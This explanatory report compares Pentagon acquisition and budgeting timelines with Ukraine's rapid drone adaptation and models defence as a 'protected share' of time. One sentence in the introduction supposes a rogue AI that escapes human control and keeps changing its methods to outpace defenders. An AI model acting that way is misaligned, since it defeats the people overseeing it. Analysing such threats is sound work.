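# Military acquisition timelines and battlefield adaptation, from Pentagon budgeting to Ukraine's drone war

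## What the two timelines are and how to compare them

Military acquisition is the process of specifying, funding, developing, testing, buying and delivering equipment, from the decision that a force needs it until it is in use. The largest US weapon programmes take, or expect to take, just over 12 years on average to get from programme start to a first usable capability, according to the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the Pentagon for Congress. The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025. Ukraine and Russia, meanwhile, change their drones and their defences against drones every two weeks to three months, according to an estimate by the analyst Samuel Bendett, reported by the Washington think tank CEPA.

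The Pentagon's 12 years is the time it takes to create a new platform, such as a submarine or a satellite network, while Ukraine's weeks are the time it takes to modify a drone that already flies, with a different camera, radio frequency or software. Dividing one figure by the other makes the Pentagon look 50 to 300 times slower, but that ratio doesn't measure how quickly each does the same task.

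A fair comparison is between the time the Pentagon takes to modify an existing system and the time needed to modify one at the front. The Pentagon still looks slower, but by less. In *Too Critical to Fail*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, Daniel Patt (2024) gave the example of the F-35 fighter, whose core software is updated in large blocks that can each take years to plan, test and deliver. Comparing the F-35 with a cheap drone is still imperfect, because a bad update to a crewed jet can kill its pilot.

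New types of equipment should likewise be compared with other new types. The US Army is only now buying its first heavy bomber drones, a class that Ukraine developed in a hurry in the spring of 2022. On that basis, CEPA puts the American cycle at three or four years and says the war evolves 12 times faster. CEPA appears to get that multiple by comparing the purchase of a new type with changes to old ones, which is the same mismatch on a smaller scale.

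The comparison is also useful outside drone warfare. A rogue AI, meaning an AI system that pursues its own course outside the control of any person or organisation, might also change its methods whenever defenders learned to counter them. Whether the defenders could keep up would then depend on two durations, which can be carefully defined using the military case.

### From a threat to an answer in use

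Any new piece of equipment, whether an aircraft carrier or a replacement antenna, goes through roughly the same stages. Somebody notices a threat, somebody writes down what the equipment must be able to do (the Pentagon calls this a requirement), and somebody finds the money. Engineers then design and test the equipment, factories produce it, and it is delivered to units, which learn to use it.

If each stage waits for the one before, the total time is the sum of the stage times. GAO describes the Pentagon's usual practice as linear development, in which officials fix the requirement at the outset and engineers work towards it through a series of milestones. Leading commercial companies develop iteratively, changing the requirement as they test and overlapping the stages, so the total time is less than the sum.

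The slowest stage is often one an outsider would not expect, such as security approval, which may take longer than writing the code. New software needs this approval, called an authority to operate, before it can run on a US military network. Patt says getting it can take months or even years. Other programmes and services often do not recognise the approval, so the wait repeats.

Fielding time, or D, is the time from a new threat's appearance to the use of a working countermeasure. A countermeasure can be any equipment, software or tactic that defeats or weakens the threat. D is a stricter measure than GAO's average because GAO counts from the formal start of a programme, when the threat may already have existed for some time.

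One case from late 2025 has dates good enough to estimate D. In October, Russian armoured vehicles began advancing under thick fog, which blinded the daylight cameras on most Ukrainian drones, and in early November they broke through the lines around the city of Pokrovsk. Ukraine responded by fitting thermal cameras, which detect heat, to a large part of its drone fleet. Russian gains peaked at about 27 square miles a day on December 1 and 2 and had fallen to about four by the end of the year, according to Institute for the Study of War figures quoted by CEPA. That suggests a D of around two months. This estimate assumes that the cameras stopped the vehicles, but Russia's losses of 35,000 killed and wounded in December may also have helped slow the advance.

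Workaround time, or R, is how long the adversary takes to get around a countermeasure once it is in use. Patt told the subcommittee that a radio in Ukraine lasts about three months before Russian forces adapt their electronic warfare to it and somebody must reprogram or replace it. Electronic warfare means jamming or deceiving radio and satellite-navigation signals, and protecting one's own. For that radio, R is about 90 days.

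One side's workaround time (R) is the other side's fielding time (D). By Patt's figures, Ukraine's Excalibur shells, American artillery rounds that steer by satellite navigation, at first hit their targets about 70% of the time. Six weeks later the rate was 6%, because Russian units had adapted their jamming. Those six weeks were R for Ukraine and D for Russia, whose army had to notice the threat, design a response and deliver it.

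### The protected share

Suppose an adversary brings in a new method on day 0. The defender has no answer until day D. The countermeasure then works for R days, until the adversary gets round it with another new method, and the defender is back where it started. The whole round lasts D + R days, and the defender has protection for R of them. If every round goes the same way, the fraction of time with a working countermeasure in place, the protected share, is

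protected share = R / (R + D)

The cases below are illustrative. They use round numbers, not measurements.

| Illustrative case | R | D | Protected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast defender, countermeasure easy to get round | 60 days | 20 days | 60/80 = 75% |
| Slow defender, countermeasure easy to get round | 60 days | 730 days | 60/790 = about 8% |
| Slow defender, countermeasure hard to get round | 730 days | 730 days | 730/1,460 = 50% |

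The two slow defenders both take two years, but one is protected more than six times as often as the other. This is entirely because its adversary has a harder time finding a workaround. A defence that is hard to get round can therefore make up for a lot of slowness.

Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by R gives 1/(1 + D/R), so only the ratio of the two times matters. Halving D therefore raises the protected share as much as doubling R. Slow organisations gain little even from a large reform. Against an adversary with an R of 60 days, a defender who cuts D from 730 days to 365 raises the protected share from 8% to 14%, while one who cuts it from 40 days to 20 raises the share from 60% to 75%. A 90% share requires D to be no more than a ninth of R, which here means under a week.

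A change is hard to counter when the other side can't respond by adding to or adjusting the equipment it already uses. Molloy, in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study based on 38 interviews, describes two ways in which the makers of FPV drones (small drones flown through their own cameras, often as one-way weapons) escaped jamming. One was to change frequency. In 2023 the drones worked mainly at 868 and 915 megahertz; by 2025 they ranged from roughly 300 to 1,200. Defenders can eventually counter this, but they need many more jammers. The other way was to steer the drone through an optical fibre that unspools behind it. This leaves no radio link to jam, so the defender needs a different kind of countermeasure.

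### Latency and output

Fielding time is a latency, the delay between a cause and the response to it. Output is the amount of equipment that arrives each month, and a force can do well on output while doing badly on latency. For example, an army might order jammers in 2023 to cover the two frequency bands then in use, and receive a thousand a month through 2025, exactly on schedule. By 2025, the jammers would still be built for the threat of two years before and would leave most of the newer range uncovered. Doubling the order would provide more jammers but would not cover any more frequencies.

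Programmes that fix their requirements years ahead risk delivering a system that is already obsolete, according to *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (Carson, 2026), a summary of the previous yearly review by GAO, the American government's auditor. GAO complained in June 2026 that the Pentagon often judges success by money spent rather than capability delivered. Spending is an even weaker guide than output, since it can rise for years before anything arrives.

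Output matters to D in one respect, because it makes sense to measure D up to the point when enough units have the countermeasure. A countermeasure that only a workshop or one well-connected brigade has protects hardly anyone. Ukraine's thermal cameras made a difference along the front only once they were on a significant part of a drone fleet numbering in the millions.

The most direct way to shorten D is to finish some of the stages before the threat appears. The slow defender described earlier has an R of 60 days and a D of 730. If designing, testing and producing took 700 of those days, and a stockpile already exists when the threat appears, the remaining D is 30 days and the protected share rises from 8% to 67%. Patriot, an American air defence system that dates from the 1970s, is a real example. In May 2023 Ukrainian forces used it to shoot down a Kinzhal, a Russian hypersonic missile,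 and the head of Lockheed Martin later cited Patriot to Congress as proof that new software can improve old systems, as Defense One (2023) reported. Lockheed has an obvious interest in that claim, but the Patriot batteries already existed, decades of upgrades had kept them useful, and nobody had to begin a programme when the Kinzhal appeared.

Approvals can also be secured in advance. Patt urged the Pentagon to make more use of a continuous authority to operate, which lets a software team whose methods and monitoring have passed review release updates without a fresh approval each time. The weakness of all such preparation is that it relies on a guess about the threat, as stockpiling Excalibur shells did.

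### Where the model breaks down

The formula treats protection as all or nothing, but Excalibur's decline was gradual. If the hit rate fell in a straight line from 70% to 6%, it averaged 38% over the six weeks, more than half the starting figure, so whether the shell "worked" for two weeks or six depends on the hit rate chosen as the cutoff. The sources also disagree about how fast the rate fell. A Washington Post report, reprinted in the Sun Journal, drew on confidential Ukrainian assessments and described a fall to below 10% over months. For these reasons, estimates of R for a single weapon can easily differ by a factor of two or three.

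It also assumes that R and D are constant. Random variation matters little, because over many rounds the share settles at the average R divided by the sum of the average R and the average D. But if the adversary learns from each round and R keeps shrinking, a share calculated from past rounds will be too high.

Another assumption is that threats come one at a time. A defender who faces three independent threats, and is protected against each one 75% of the time, is safe from all three only 42% of the time. Real adversaries also change their methods before a countermeasure arrives. Drone makers alter frequencies for their own reasons, so a countermeasure that takes two years may arrive after the threat it was designed for has disappeared. In that case the slow defender's 8% is too high, and the true figure is nearer zero.

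Finally, the protected share measures days covered, but it does not measure damage. Being covered three days in four might be tolerable for a supply route under drone attack, but it would help very little against an attack that needs to succeed only once.

### Boyd's loop

Military writers usually discuss this kind of contest using the theory that John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former Korean War fighter pilot, developed from the 1970s on. Boyd described combat as a repeating loop in which combatants observe what is happening, orient (make sense of it in light of experience, training and culture), decide and act. In *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, he advised working at a faster tempo than the adversary or, better, getting inside the adversary's loop, so that it keeps responding to an outdated picture of events. Another of his slides recommends compressing one's own time while stretching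 out the adversary's, which in the terms used above means lowering D and raising R together.

The standard objection is that speed helps only if the decisions are sound. Daniels (2021) argues in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI* that quicker decisions are not necessarily better, and doubts that a model of two pilots in a dogfight scales up to large organisations with many loops running at different paces. Boyd would probably have agreed with the first point. He thought advantage came from orientation and not from speed alone, as Raska (2025) explains in a short history of the idea in *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making*. The second point is harder to answer. Acquisition is a good example, since the people who notice a threat, fund a response and test it often work in separate organisations.

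The formula can account for bad decisions, but only crudely. A countermeasure based on a misreading of the threat never works, so its R is zero, and the protected share is zero however small D is. Separating speed from judgement is harder in the field. According to Patt, Ukrainian units with their own programmers, who can rewrite drone software on the spot, get about 50% effectiveness from their drones, while units that depend on outside companies struggle to reach 20%. The first group has a shorter D, but its programmers also work close to the operators and may understand the problem better, so the two percentages are not enough to determine how much of the gain came from speed and how much from judgement.

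## How the Pentagon budget turns a need into money

Officials who notice a new threat usually can't pay for a countermeasure until Congress approves money for it, and the wait is often about two years. The Pentagon decides what to request through a yearly process called planning, programming, budgeting and execution (PPBE). The process follows a fixed calendar, so if a threat appears just after a deadline, officials usually have to wait for the next year's round.

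The Commission on PPBE Reform (2024), a 14-member body that Congress created to examine the process, gives a detailed public account of it. Over two years, the Commission held more than 400 interviews with officials, congressional staff, companies and researchers. The Pentagon declined to show it the yearly planning guidance, so its account of that document relies only on interviews and its members' own experience.

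### The phases in order

Robert McNamara introduced the system in January 1961, adapting one he had used at the Ford Motor Company. He wanted the secretary of defense to compare forces and weapons across all the services, using cost estimates that covered several years and analysis by an independent staff. This suits a decision such as how many missile submarines to build, where a year of study is worthwhile to avoid a mistake that would last for decades, but it is much less suited to buying a jammer that will be useful for 60 days. Melvin Laird, a later secretary, gave the services back the job of drafting their own programmes in the 1970s, and the Pentagon added "execution" to the system's name in 2003.

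In the planning phase, officials turn the national strategies into the Defense Planning Guidance, which is due each February. It came late in seven of the ten years from 2014 to 2023. The services can't wait for it, so their planners work from drafts or the previous year's version and have to adjust if the final text differs.

Programming is the longest phase inside the Pentagon. Each service spends at least a year writing a plan that covers the coming budget year and at least four more. It submits the plan in the summer. The Pentagon's analysis office, Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation, then recommends changes, and the deputy secretary of defense decides. The total is fixed in advance, so anyone who wants to add a program has to find another to cut.

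Budgeting overlaps with this review. The comptroller's staff check the prices and whether the services can spend the money in the time allowed, and the White House budget office makes its own changes. The president's request is due in Congress on the first Monday of February. Although the process as a whole is too slow, this step, one of the most important, is often rushed. Officials told the Commission that they often have only two to four weeks to prepare the budget properly, when six to eight would be best.

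Congress then works on two kinds of law. The National Defense Authorization Act sets policy and authorises programmes, while an appropriations act provides money for a stated purpose and period. The execution phase begins with the fiscal year on October 1. During this phase, the White House budget office releases the money and the services sign contracts.

These cycles overlap. In the Commission's example, the services build their programme for 2027 while other staff plan for 2028 and beyond, finish the estimates for 2026, defend the 2025 request before Congress and spend the money for 2024. A delay in one year's budget therefore upsets the assumptions behind the next.

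### One idea, month by month

*Defense Resourcing for the Future*, a presentation by the Commission's executive director, Sayer (2024), charts a typical cycle from "I have an idea!" to "I can finally execute my idea". According to the slide, to start something new in fiscal 2025, the Pentagon needed to have the idea in 2023 or earlier. The table below assumes the idea came in January 2023. It uses the normal due date for every step except the last, which uses the date the 2025 stopgap funding actually ended, given in GAO's *Defense Budget* (2026).

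| Date | Step | Months since the idea |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | An official has the idea | 0 |
| February 2023 | Planning guidance due | 1 |
| July 2023 | The service submits its five-year programme | 6 |
| September 2023 | Detailed budget estimates are with the comptroller, and the review is under way | 8 |
| February 2024 | President's request due in Congress | 13 |
| October 2024 | Fiscal 2025 begins, under stopgap funding | 21 |
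| March 2025 | Congress passes full-year funding | 26 |

On the normal schedule, the idea spends 13 months in the executive branch and eight in Congress. The late budget adds another five months, and contracting comes after that.

This official was fairly lucky to have the idea in January, when the service was about halfway through building its programme and could still add it. An official who had the same idea in August 2023, just after the service submitted its plan, would have had to aim for fiscal 2026, which began 26 months later. A stopgap of average length would have extended the wait to 30 months. The Commission on PPBE Reform reported that an issue often takes two years to get through every phase, including contracting, and sometimes four or more.

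A wait of 26 months is about 790 days. If an adversary needs 60 days to get around a countermeasure, the protected share is 60/(60 + 790), or about 7%, even if engineering and production take no time. Senior leaders can add an urgent item late in the budget process, but only if they consider it important enough and everyone involved agrees to the change. The 26-month wait therefore applies to ordinary ideas, including the responses to most new threats until a senior leader takes notice.

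### Why existing money is hard to move

The Pentagon has limited freedom to fund a new need from money that Congress has already voted, which would be the obvious shortcut. Its base budget was $838.5 billion in fiscal 2026, and a small countermeasure might cost a few million, but Congress votes the money in separate accounts, which officials call "colours of money", each with its own purpose and expiry date. According to GAO, money for operations and maintenance is typically available for one year, research and development money for two, and procurement money for three.

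A drone workshop near the front in Ukraine might design a new antenna, buy a hundred and repair the broken ones in the same week. The Pentagon would pay for the design from a research account, the purchase from a procurement account and the repairs from an operations account. Officials who misjudged the split two years earlier can have plenty of money in one account and none in the one they need.

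Each account is further divided into line items. TITAN, an Army ground station that gathers intelligence for targeting, has funding spread over two appropriations, four line items and four volumes of written justification, according to Sayer. The Army had to move some of TITAN's fiscal 2024 procurement money into research because of the state of the technology. When a technology is ready early, a programme can have the opposite problem, with money for more research but no way to start buying.

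Moving money to another purpose is called reprogramming. The Pentagon can do this without asking Congress first if the amount is below a set threshold. Larger changes need approval from every congressional defence committee. The Pentagon sends its main package of requests once a year, by the end of June. Congress also caps the total that the Pentagon may transfer between accounts. The cap was $8 billion in fiscal 2025, up from $6 billion. That $8 billion is less than 1% of the 2026 base budget.

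According to Sayer's notes, a reprogramming takes about three months or longer, while a new budget cycle takes two years or more. With a 60-day workaround time, cutting the wait for money from 26 months to three would raise the best possible protected share from about 7% to 40%. The shorter wait helps explain why the Pentagon used reprogramming to get some of the first money for Replicator, its 2023 drone initiative. But reprogramming takes money from another programme, whose managers and supporters in Congress may object.

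Most operating money expires on September 30 and can't be saved for a threat that might appear in October, so managers who have some left in August have a reason to spend it on whatever they can buy quickly. Congress limits this rush by requiring the Pentagon to commit 80% of the money by the end of July, but that also means managers can't hold much back for emergencies.

### Late budgets and the bar on new starts

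When Congress hasn't passed an appropriation by October 1, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that roughly continues the previous year's spending. The Pentagon generally can't use stopgap money to start a new programme or raise a production rate. An approved countermeasure may therefore have to wait even if it has a design, a factory and a place in the president's budget request.

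The Pentagon has worked under stopgap continuing resolutions in all but 12 of the 49 fiscal years to 2025, according to GAO, which originally printed "all but 4" and corrected it in February 2026. From 2011 to 2025, these resolutions lasted an average of 123 days a year. The Pentagon avoided them in only one of those years, fiscal 2019, and in 2017 they lasted 216 days.

The extent of the harm is less clear than Pentagon leaders tend to suggest. GAO surveyed 74 acquisition programmes, of which 36 reported effects on their schedules, such as late contracts or deliveries, and 33 reported little or no effect. GAO chose programmes with large budgets or large changes in funding, so the sample doesn't represent the thousands of others, and the answers came from the programmes' own officials. Still, the bar affects new or growing programmes most, and a response to a new threat is likely to be both.

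Spending records show the delay more directly. By the end of March, the Pentagon had committed 41% of its research money in years with stopgaps of three months or less, and 31% in years with longer ones. Research commitments had mostly caught up by the end of September, when the figures were 84% and 81%. Procurement recovered less well, with 74% committed by September in years with short stopgaps and 67% in the others.

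For fiscal 2025, Congress passed two stopgaps and then, in March 2025, a full-year continuing resolution instead of a normal budget. Unlike a typical continuing resolution, it set specific amounts for the Pentagon's accounts and allowed new starts, except for those that Congress had prohibited in 2024 or that appeared in neither the House nor the Senate committee's defence bill. The official with the idea in January 2023 would have got the money only if one of those committees had included it. In fiscal 2026, the Pentagon went through two funding lapses and a continuing resolution before it received full-year money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations*.

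Fiscal 2027 also began under a stopgap. Congress extended the previous year's spending levels to December 11, leaving the Pentagon with $838.5 billion instead of the $1.5 trillion it wanted (Hadley, 2026, *Congress Passes Short-Term Funding, Putting DOD's $1.5T Budget on Hold*). The Senate's appropriators were still preparing their own defence bill in mid-November, six weeks into the fiscal year.

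With the deadline approaching, the White House asked Congress for exceptions, known as anomalies, for 22 Pentagon programmes. The requests included spending authority for counter-drone programmes, according to *White House Sends Congress 'Anomalies' Requests for Stopgap Funding* (Rosenberg, 2026).

The matter was unsettled on December 4, 2026. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, had begun preparing a bill to combine another stopgap with the yearly defence policy act, according to *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026). Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, feared the extra items would sink the funding deal and told an interviewer "No way". Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the Senate Appropriations Committee, expected a stopgap into February or March, while the administration reportedly suggested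 March 31, according to *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026). A stopgap to March 31 would leave the Pentagon without a full budget for the first half of the fiscal year.

### What the Commission proposed, and what became of it

The Commission on PPBE Reform concluded in March 2024 that the process could not respond to threats and new technology as quickly as the Pentagon needed. It also blamed late guidance, late budgets and old computer systems that made it hard to find reliable figures. But it wanted to keep some of what McNamara had built, because the members thought the process brought useful analysis to big decisions, let the services and commanders make their case, and made leaders consider costs beyond the next year.

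Its 28 recommendations range from better staff training to replacing PPBE with a new Defense Resourcing System. The new system would merge the services' separate programme and budget submissions into one, so that two offices would no longer have to review different versions of the same plan. It would also require firmer guidance by February.

Several of the other proposals deal directly with the obstacles described above:

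- Congress would vote money by capability, such as tactical aviation, with research and procurement for each system shown together.
- The Pentagon could pay for software with any colour of money.
- It could carry 5% of its operating money into a second year.
- The thresholds for reprogramming without prior approval would rise to $25 million for research and $40 million for procurement, in line with the growth of the budget since 2003.
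- New programmes could start under a continuing resolution if the president had requested them and the relevant committees in both chambers had approved them.

The last of these would have the clearest effect on the 26-month example, removing up to five months because the official could start in October 2024 instead of March 2025. The higher thresholds could save much more time for a cheap countermeasure, since a $20 million purchase might go ahead without a vote or a new budget cycle. Neither change would help much with an expensive new weapon, which would still need its own place in the budget.

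Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up the recommended team to oversee the reforms in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, according to the Department of War's *Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution (PPBE) Reform* page. By March 2024, the Pentagon had also written plans for 13 of the Commission's interim recommendations. These are first steps and do not themselves shorten the wait for money.

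The larger changes had not taken effect by late 2026. The Pentagon's reform page still describes PPBE as the current process and modernising it as work to be done. In November 2026 the White House was still asking for exceptions one programme at a time, which it would hardly have needed to do if Congress had adopted the general rule on new starts. The 2025 full-year law came close to that rule, but only for one year.

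The Commission wanted the budget request for fiscal 2028, due in February 2027, to organize money by capability. For now Congress is keeping the old structure. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), the draft bill for fiscal 2027, opens with a separate sum for each service's personnel, to the nearest thousand dollars.

Progress is slow partly because the Pentagon needs Congress to change the thresholds, the expiry dates and the rules for stopgaps, though it can improve its own training and guidance. The Congressional Research Service's *PPBE Reform Commission Final Report Recommendations* (2024) pointed out that such changes could also alter how much Congress can oversee.

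### The case for congressional control

The Constitution gives Congress control of public spending, and Congress exercises that control through many of the rules that slow the Pentagon down. Separate accounts and line items stop officials from requesting money for aircraft and spending it on something else. Expiry dates make them come back each year and explain what they did with the last appropriation. The Pentagon also publishes its unclassified budget justifications, so citizens and companies can see what it plans to buy.

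Congressional appropriators pointed to the Pentagon's financial audits in the statement that accompanied the fiscal 2024 defence appropriations. Most of the audits were still ending without an opinion because the auditors could not get enough evidence to judge the accounts. The appropriators therefore wrote that "caution is paramount when considering the relaxation of financial controls". Although a failed audit doesn't prove that the Pentagon would waste money it could move more freely, Congress might have trouble finding out if it did. This seems a good reason to begin with small sums and prompt reporting.

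The argument is weaker as a defence of late budgets. Congress would lose no control by passing appropriations on time, and that alone would have saved five months in the 26-month example. The proposed rule on new starts would also leave the decision with lawmakers, since their committees would have to approve each programme first. The higher thresholds and combined accounts, however, would transfer power from Congress to the Pentagon.

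That transfer has become harder to ask for since January 2025. The United States Studies Centre's *Trump, Congress and the battle for the defence budget* describes an effort by the Trump administration to weaken lawmakers' control of spending, including by withholding information and by rescission (cancelling money already voted). The administration has also relied on reconciliation, which lets a bare Senate majority pass certain budget laws. Republicans used it in 2025 to give the Pentagon a large sum outside the yearly appropriations.

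The reconciliation money was in some respects what reformers had been asking for. It came outside the usual accounts and remained available for several years, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *DoD's 2026 Budget Request and Plan for Funding* (2026). But the Pentagon produced no five-year programme for fiscal 2026, so Congress had more flexible money to oversee and less information about what later spending it would lead to. For fiscal 2027, Senate appropriators proposed moving nearly $69 billion that the administration had requested as one-time mandatory spending into the regular annual bill. They wanted the funding to be stable and predictable, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*.

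The F-15EX fighter shows why predictability matters to the programmes too. Almost all of its procurement money for fiscal 2026 came through reconciliation, which a continuing resolution does not extend. As Hadley reported, the programme therefore began fiscal 2027 with $115 million, less than 5% of the $2.65 billion officials had requested.

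## How major weapons are developed, and how wartime exceptions worked

The Pentagon takes about 12 years to deliver a major weapon. During that time it works through a series of approvals meant to keep it from buying large numbers of something that doesn't work. In Iraq and Afghanistan, it skipped or overlapped many of these approvals to protect troops from roadside bombs, and it delivered thousands of armoured trucks a little over three years after commanders first asked for them.

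### The standard route

A programme traditionally starts with a requirement. Staff in one of the services describe something their forces can't do, such as detect a certain kind of missile at a certain range. Senior officers then confirm that the need is real, which the Pentagon calls validation. Analysts compare possible solutions, such as a new radar, an upgrade to an old one or better use of satellites.

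The programme then needs approval at three main points. Milestone A allows work on the riskiest technologies and early prototypes. Milestone B starts full development and sets a baseline, the official target for the programme's cost, schedule and performance. Milestone C opens production, usually in small numbers at first, while troops test the equipment in realistic conditions. Good results lead to full-rate production. GAO treats a weapon as delivered when it reaches initial operational capability, which usually means that some units have it and can operate and maintain it.

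A problem at one stage can send a programme back to an earlier one. Peter Modigliani, a contractor who supported Air Force acquisition, described a hypothetical case in the magazine Defense AT&L (2010). The managers of a well-run programme with strong support discover that a key technology will take longer than they estimated two years before. Under a 2009 law, a programme that ran 25% over cost or schedule was cancelled by default. To avoid cancellation, the managers would need a new cost estimate, which typically took six months, as well as a study of what went wrong and a fresh review of the requirement. They would then spend another six months repeating Milestone A. Modigliani thought this could easily add a year or two. He was arguing against the law and chose his example to suit, but it helps explain why a manager might prefer not to reopen a requirement when the threat changes.

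### Building for an old threat

Fixing the requirement at the start can leave a force with equipment designed for an old threat, like the jammers described earlier that were built for two frequency bands. On a 12-year programme, the delay can be much longer. If an army asks in 2026 for a radar that can detect drones above a certain size, and drone makers switch to a smaller design in 2028, the radar will be ten years out of date when it arrives in 2038.

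User feedback helps only if the design can still change. The Army holds feedback sessions with soldiers about every six months for its XM30 infantry fighting vehicle, but GAO warns that the vehicle's highly detailed requirements could limit the Army's ability to act on the feedback. In 2019, GAO found that the programme developing OCX, the Air Force's new control system for GPS satellites, was not using feedback from operators and that its list of unresolved problems was growing. In late 2025, after 13 years of development and more than $7 billion in spending, the Air Force's acquisition chief recommended cancelling OCX.

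GAO wants programmes to start with a minimum viable product, a first version with just enough capability to be worth using, and then improve it in steps. Of 48 programmes it questioned, 16 had or planned a version that met all its criteria. Some officials say the idea doesn't suit their equipment. The Army office developing a replacement for the Stinger anti-aircraft missile told GAO that every function is essential. That argument is reasonable for the missile itself but less convincing for the software and sensors around it.

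In a 2025 memorandum, the defense secretary changed the first step, setting requirements, by ending JCIDS, the system through which a joint council reviewed the services' requirements. The services now approve most of their own requirements, while the council focuses on ranking problems that several services share. This removes one review, but a service can still commit to a requirement too early.

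### What the 12-year average covers

GAO's July 2026 assessment covers 104 of the Pentagon's costliest programmes, which together will cost more than $2.4 trillion to develop and buy. Of these, 75 are major programmes that have formally started, 23 use a faster route called the middle tier, and six have not yet started. The total leaves out classified programmes and the cost of running the equipment.

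The average of just over 12 years applies only to the 75 major programmes, and not even to all of them.

| Major programmes | Number | Average time from start to initial operational capability |
|---|---|---|
| Already delivered | 43 | 132 months (11 years) |
| Not yet delivered, with a planned date | 17 | 149 months (12.4 years), estimated |
| No date reported, or date classified | 15 | Not available |

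The 12-year figure matches the 17 programmes that have yet to deliver, so it is a forecast. Combining those 17 with the 43 finished programmes gives about 137 months, or 11.4 years.

The forecast is probably too low. It omits six programmes that are working out new dates, most of them because of long delays. Another eight have postponed important steps, such as operational testing or the decision to begin full production, without moving the final date. The Navy's Columbia-class missile submarine has officially slipped by six months, but the programme estimates that the first boat is at least 18 months behind its contracted delivery date. GAO therefore expects the average to rise.

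Average delivery times leave out programmes that never deliver. The Army cancelled the M-10 Booker, an armoured vehicle with a large gun, after more than seven years. The Navy cut its Constellation-class frigate programme from 20 ships to two after more than five years. Anyone who was waiting for one of those weapons has to wait again for a replacement, and the figures for that replacement will not include the years already spent waiting.

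### The middle tier

Congress created the middle tier of acquisition in 2015 for programmes that could finish within five years. It has one track for building prototypes and another for producing designs that need little further work. Both tracks avoid much of the standard route's paperwork. GAO's assessment includes 23 expensive middle-tier programmes, which together will cost at least $49 billion.

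The middle-tier route is meant for technology that already works, but the Pentagon has no clear rule about how mature it must be. Engineers rate technology readiness on a scale from 1, a basic scientific principle, to 9, a system proven in operations. GAO generally wants a 7, a prototype that has worked in realistic conditions, but accepts a 6 for satellites because testing in space is difficult. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of the 40 programmes it examined entered the middle tier with immature technologies, some at only 3 or 4.

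The F-15EX, a new version of a fighter that first flew in the 1970s, entered the middle tier with technologies at readiness level 7 or above and reached full-rate production within five years. The programme to build new engines for the B-52 bomber expects to take 14 years, including seven after leaving the middle tier. The Air Force's Hypersonic Attack Cruise Missile programme has cut its planned test flights from seven to five, and officials told GAO that the schedule had "effectively zero margin" left, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines*.

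These cases aren't a fair test of the middle tier, because updating an F-15 is easier than inventing a hypersonic missile. GAO also looked at the most expensive programmes, and smaller ones may do better. Still, changing the approval process can't do much for a programme delayed mainly by technology that doesn't work yet.

The five-year limit is also looser than it sounds. The Army put the XM30 into the middle tier in 2018, but the Pentagon counts the five years from 2021, when the Army first committed money. The Army didn't identify the vehicle's critical technologies until seven years after the XM30 entered the middle tier, and two of the 16 are still immature. GAO has recommended that programmes start with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately. The Pentagon agreed, but GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

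### The IVAS headset

The Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS) shows that a programme can produce equipment quickly and still deliver nothing useful. IVAS, an augmented-reality headset developed by Microsoft, displays information and sensor images in front of a soldier's eyes. The Army developed three versions through the middle tier between 2018 and 2025.

The Army bought almost 10,000 of the first two versions of the headset, 1.0 and 1.1. Soldiers found them difficult to wear, and an Army evaluation found that they performed no better than existing equipment. All of them will stay in storage. Version 1.2 was meant to be more comfortable and work better in low light, but the Army has decided not to produce it. It plans to use 400 of the version 1.2 headsets to help design a successor, Soldier Borne Mission Command. In April 2025, it approved transferring the contract to another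 company, Anduril.

GAO found no fault with how the IVAS programme collected feedback from soldiers, but the Army didn't do enough with that feedback. Soldiers criticised version 1.0 during operational testing, and the Army then produced version 1.1 without any operational testing. The programme produced thousands of headsets, but no unit received one worth using. The Army says the successor builds on what it learned and will have a modular design, which would let the Army replace parts individually.

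### The November 2025 strategy

The Pentagon's latest attempt to speed up this process is the Acquisition Transformation Strategy, published in November 2025. Under it, officials are to manage related weapons together instead of one programme at a time, use modular designs where practical and match the amount of testing to the programme's size. They also plan to replace the formal analysis of alternatives and to treat feedback from troops as a measure of a product's quality. Middle-tier programmes would have to plan how their technologies will mature.

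The Pentagon is also considering a new way to acquire complete "kill chains", the linked sensors, communications and weapons that find and strike a target. The new route would aim to assemble one from commercial products within 24 months of a commander's request. That would be much faster than 12 years, but if an adversary finds a workaround in 60 days, the protected share is still only about 8%.

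It is too early to measure what the strategy has achieved. GAO's figures for individual programmes mostly date from January 2026, two months after the strategy came out, so the rise in the average does not show whether it works. There are reasons for caution, though. In 2024 and 2025, GAO found that the Pentagon had struggled to carry out earlier reforms with the same goal. Most of the programmes GAO questioned for its 2026 assessment reported workforce problems, and most were not replacing the staff they had lost.

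### Roadside bombs and jammers

The Pentagon has moved faster in wartime. In Iraq and Afghanistan, insurgents hid improvised explosive devices beside and under the roads that American troops used. By July 2008, these bombs accounted for about 75% of casualties in combat operations, according to *Rapid Acquisition of MRAP Vehicles*, testimony to a House panel by GAO's Michael Sullivan (2009).

Insurgents set off many of the early bombs by radio, often with parts from mobile phones or garage-door openers. American forces fitted their vehicles with jammers. Bomb-makers first tried other frequencies, and many then switched to wires, pressure plates and infrared sensors, which used no radio signal. Drone makers in Ukraine later avoided jamming in a similar way by replacing radio links with optical fibre.

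The jammers were still useful after insurgents gave up radio control, because the switch lost insurgents some safety and some choice of target. Troops could follow a wire to the person holding the other end, and a pressure plate could be set off by a farmer's truck as easily as by a military one. The protected share doesn't capture this benefit because it treats protection as all or nothing.

### Buying the MRAPs

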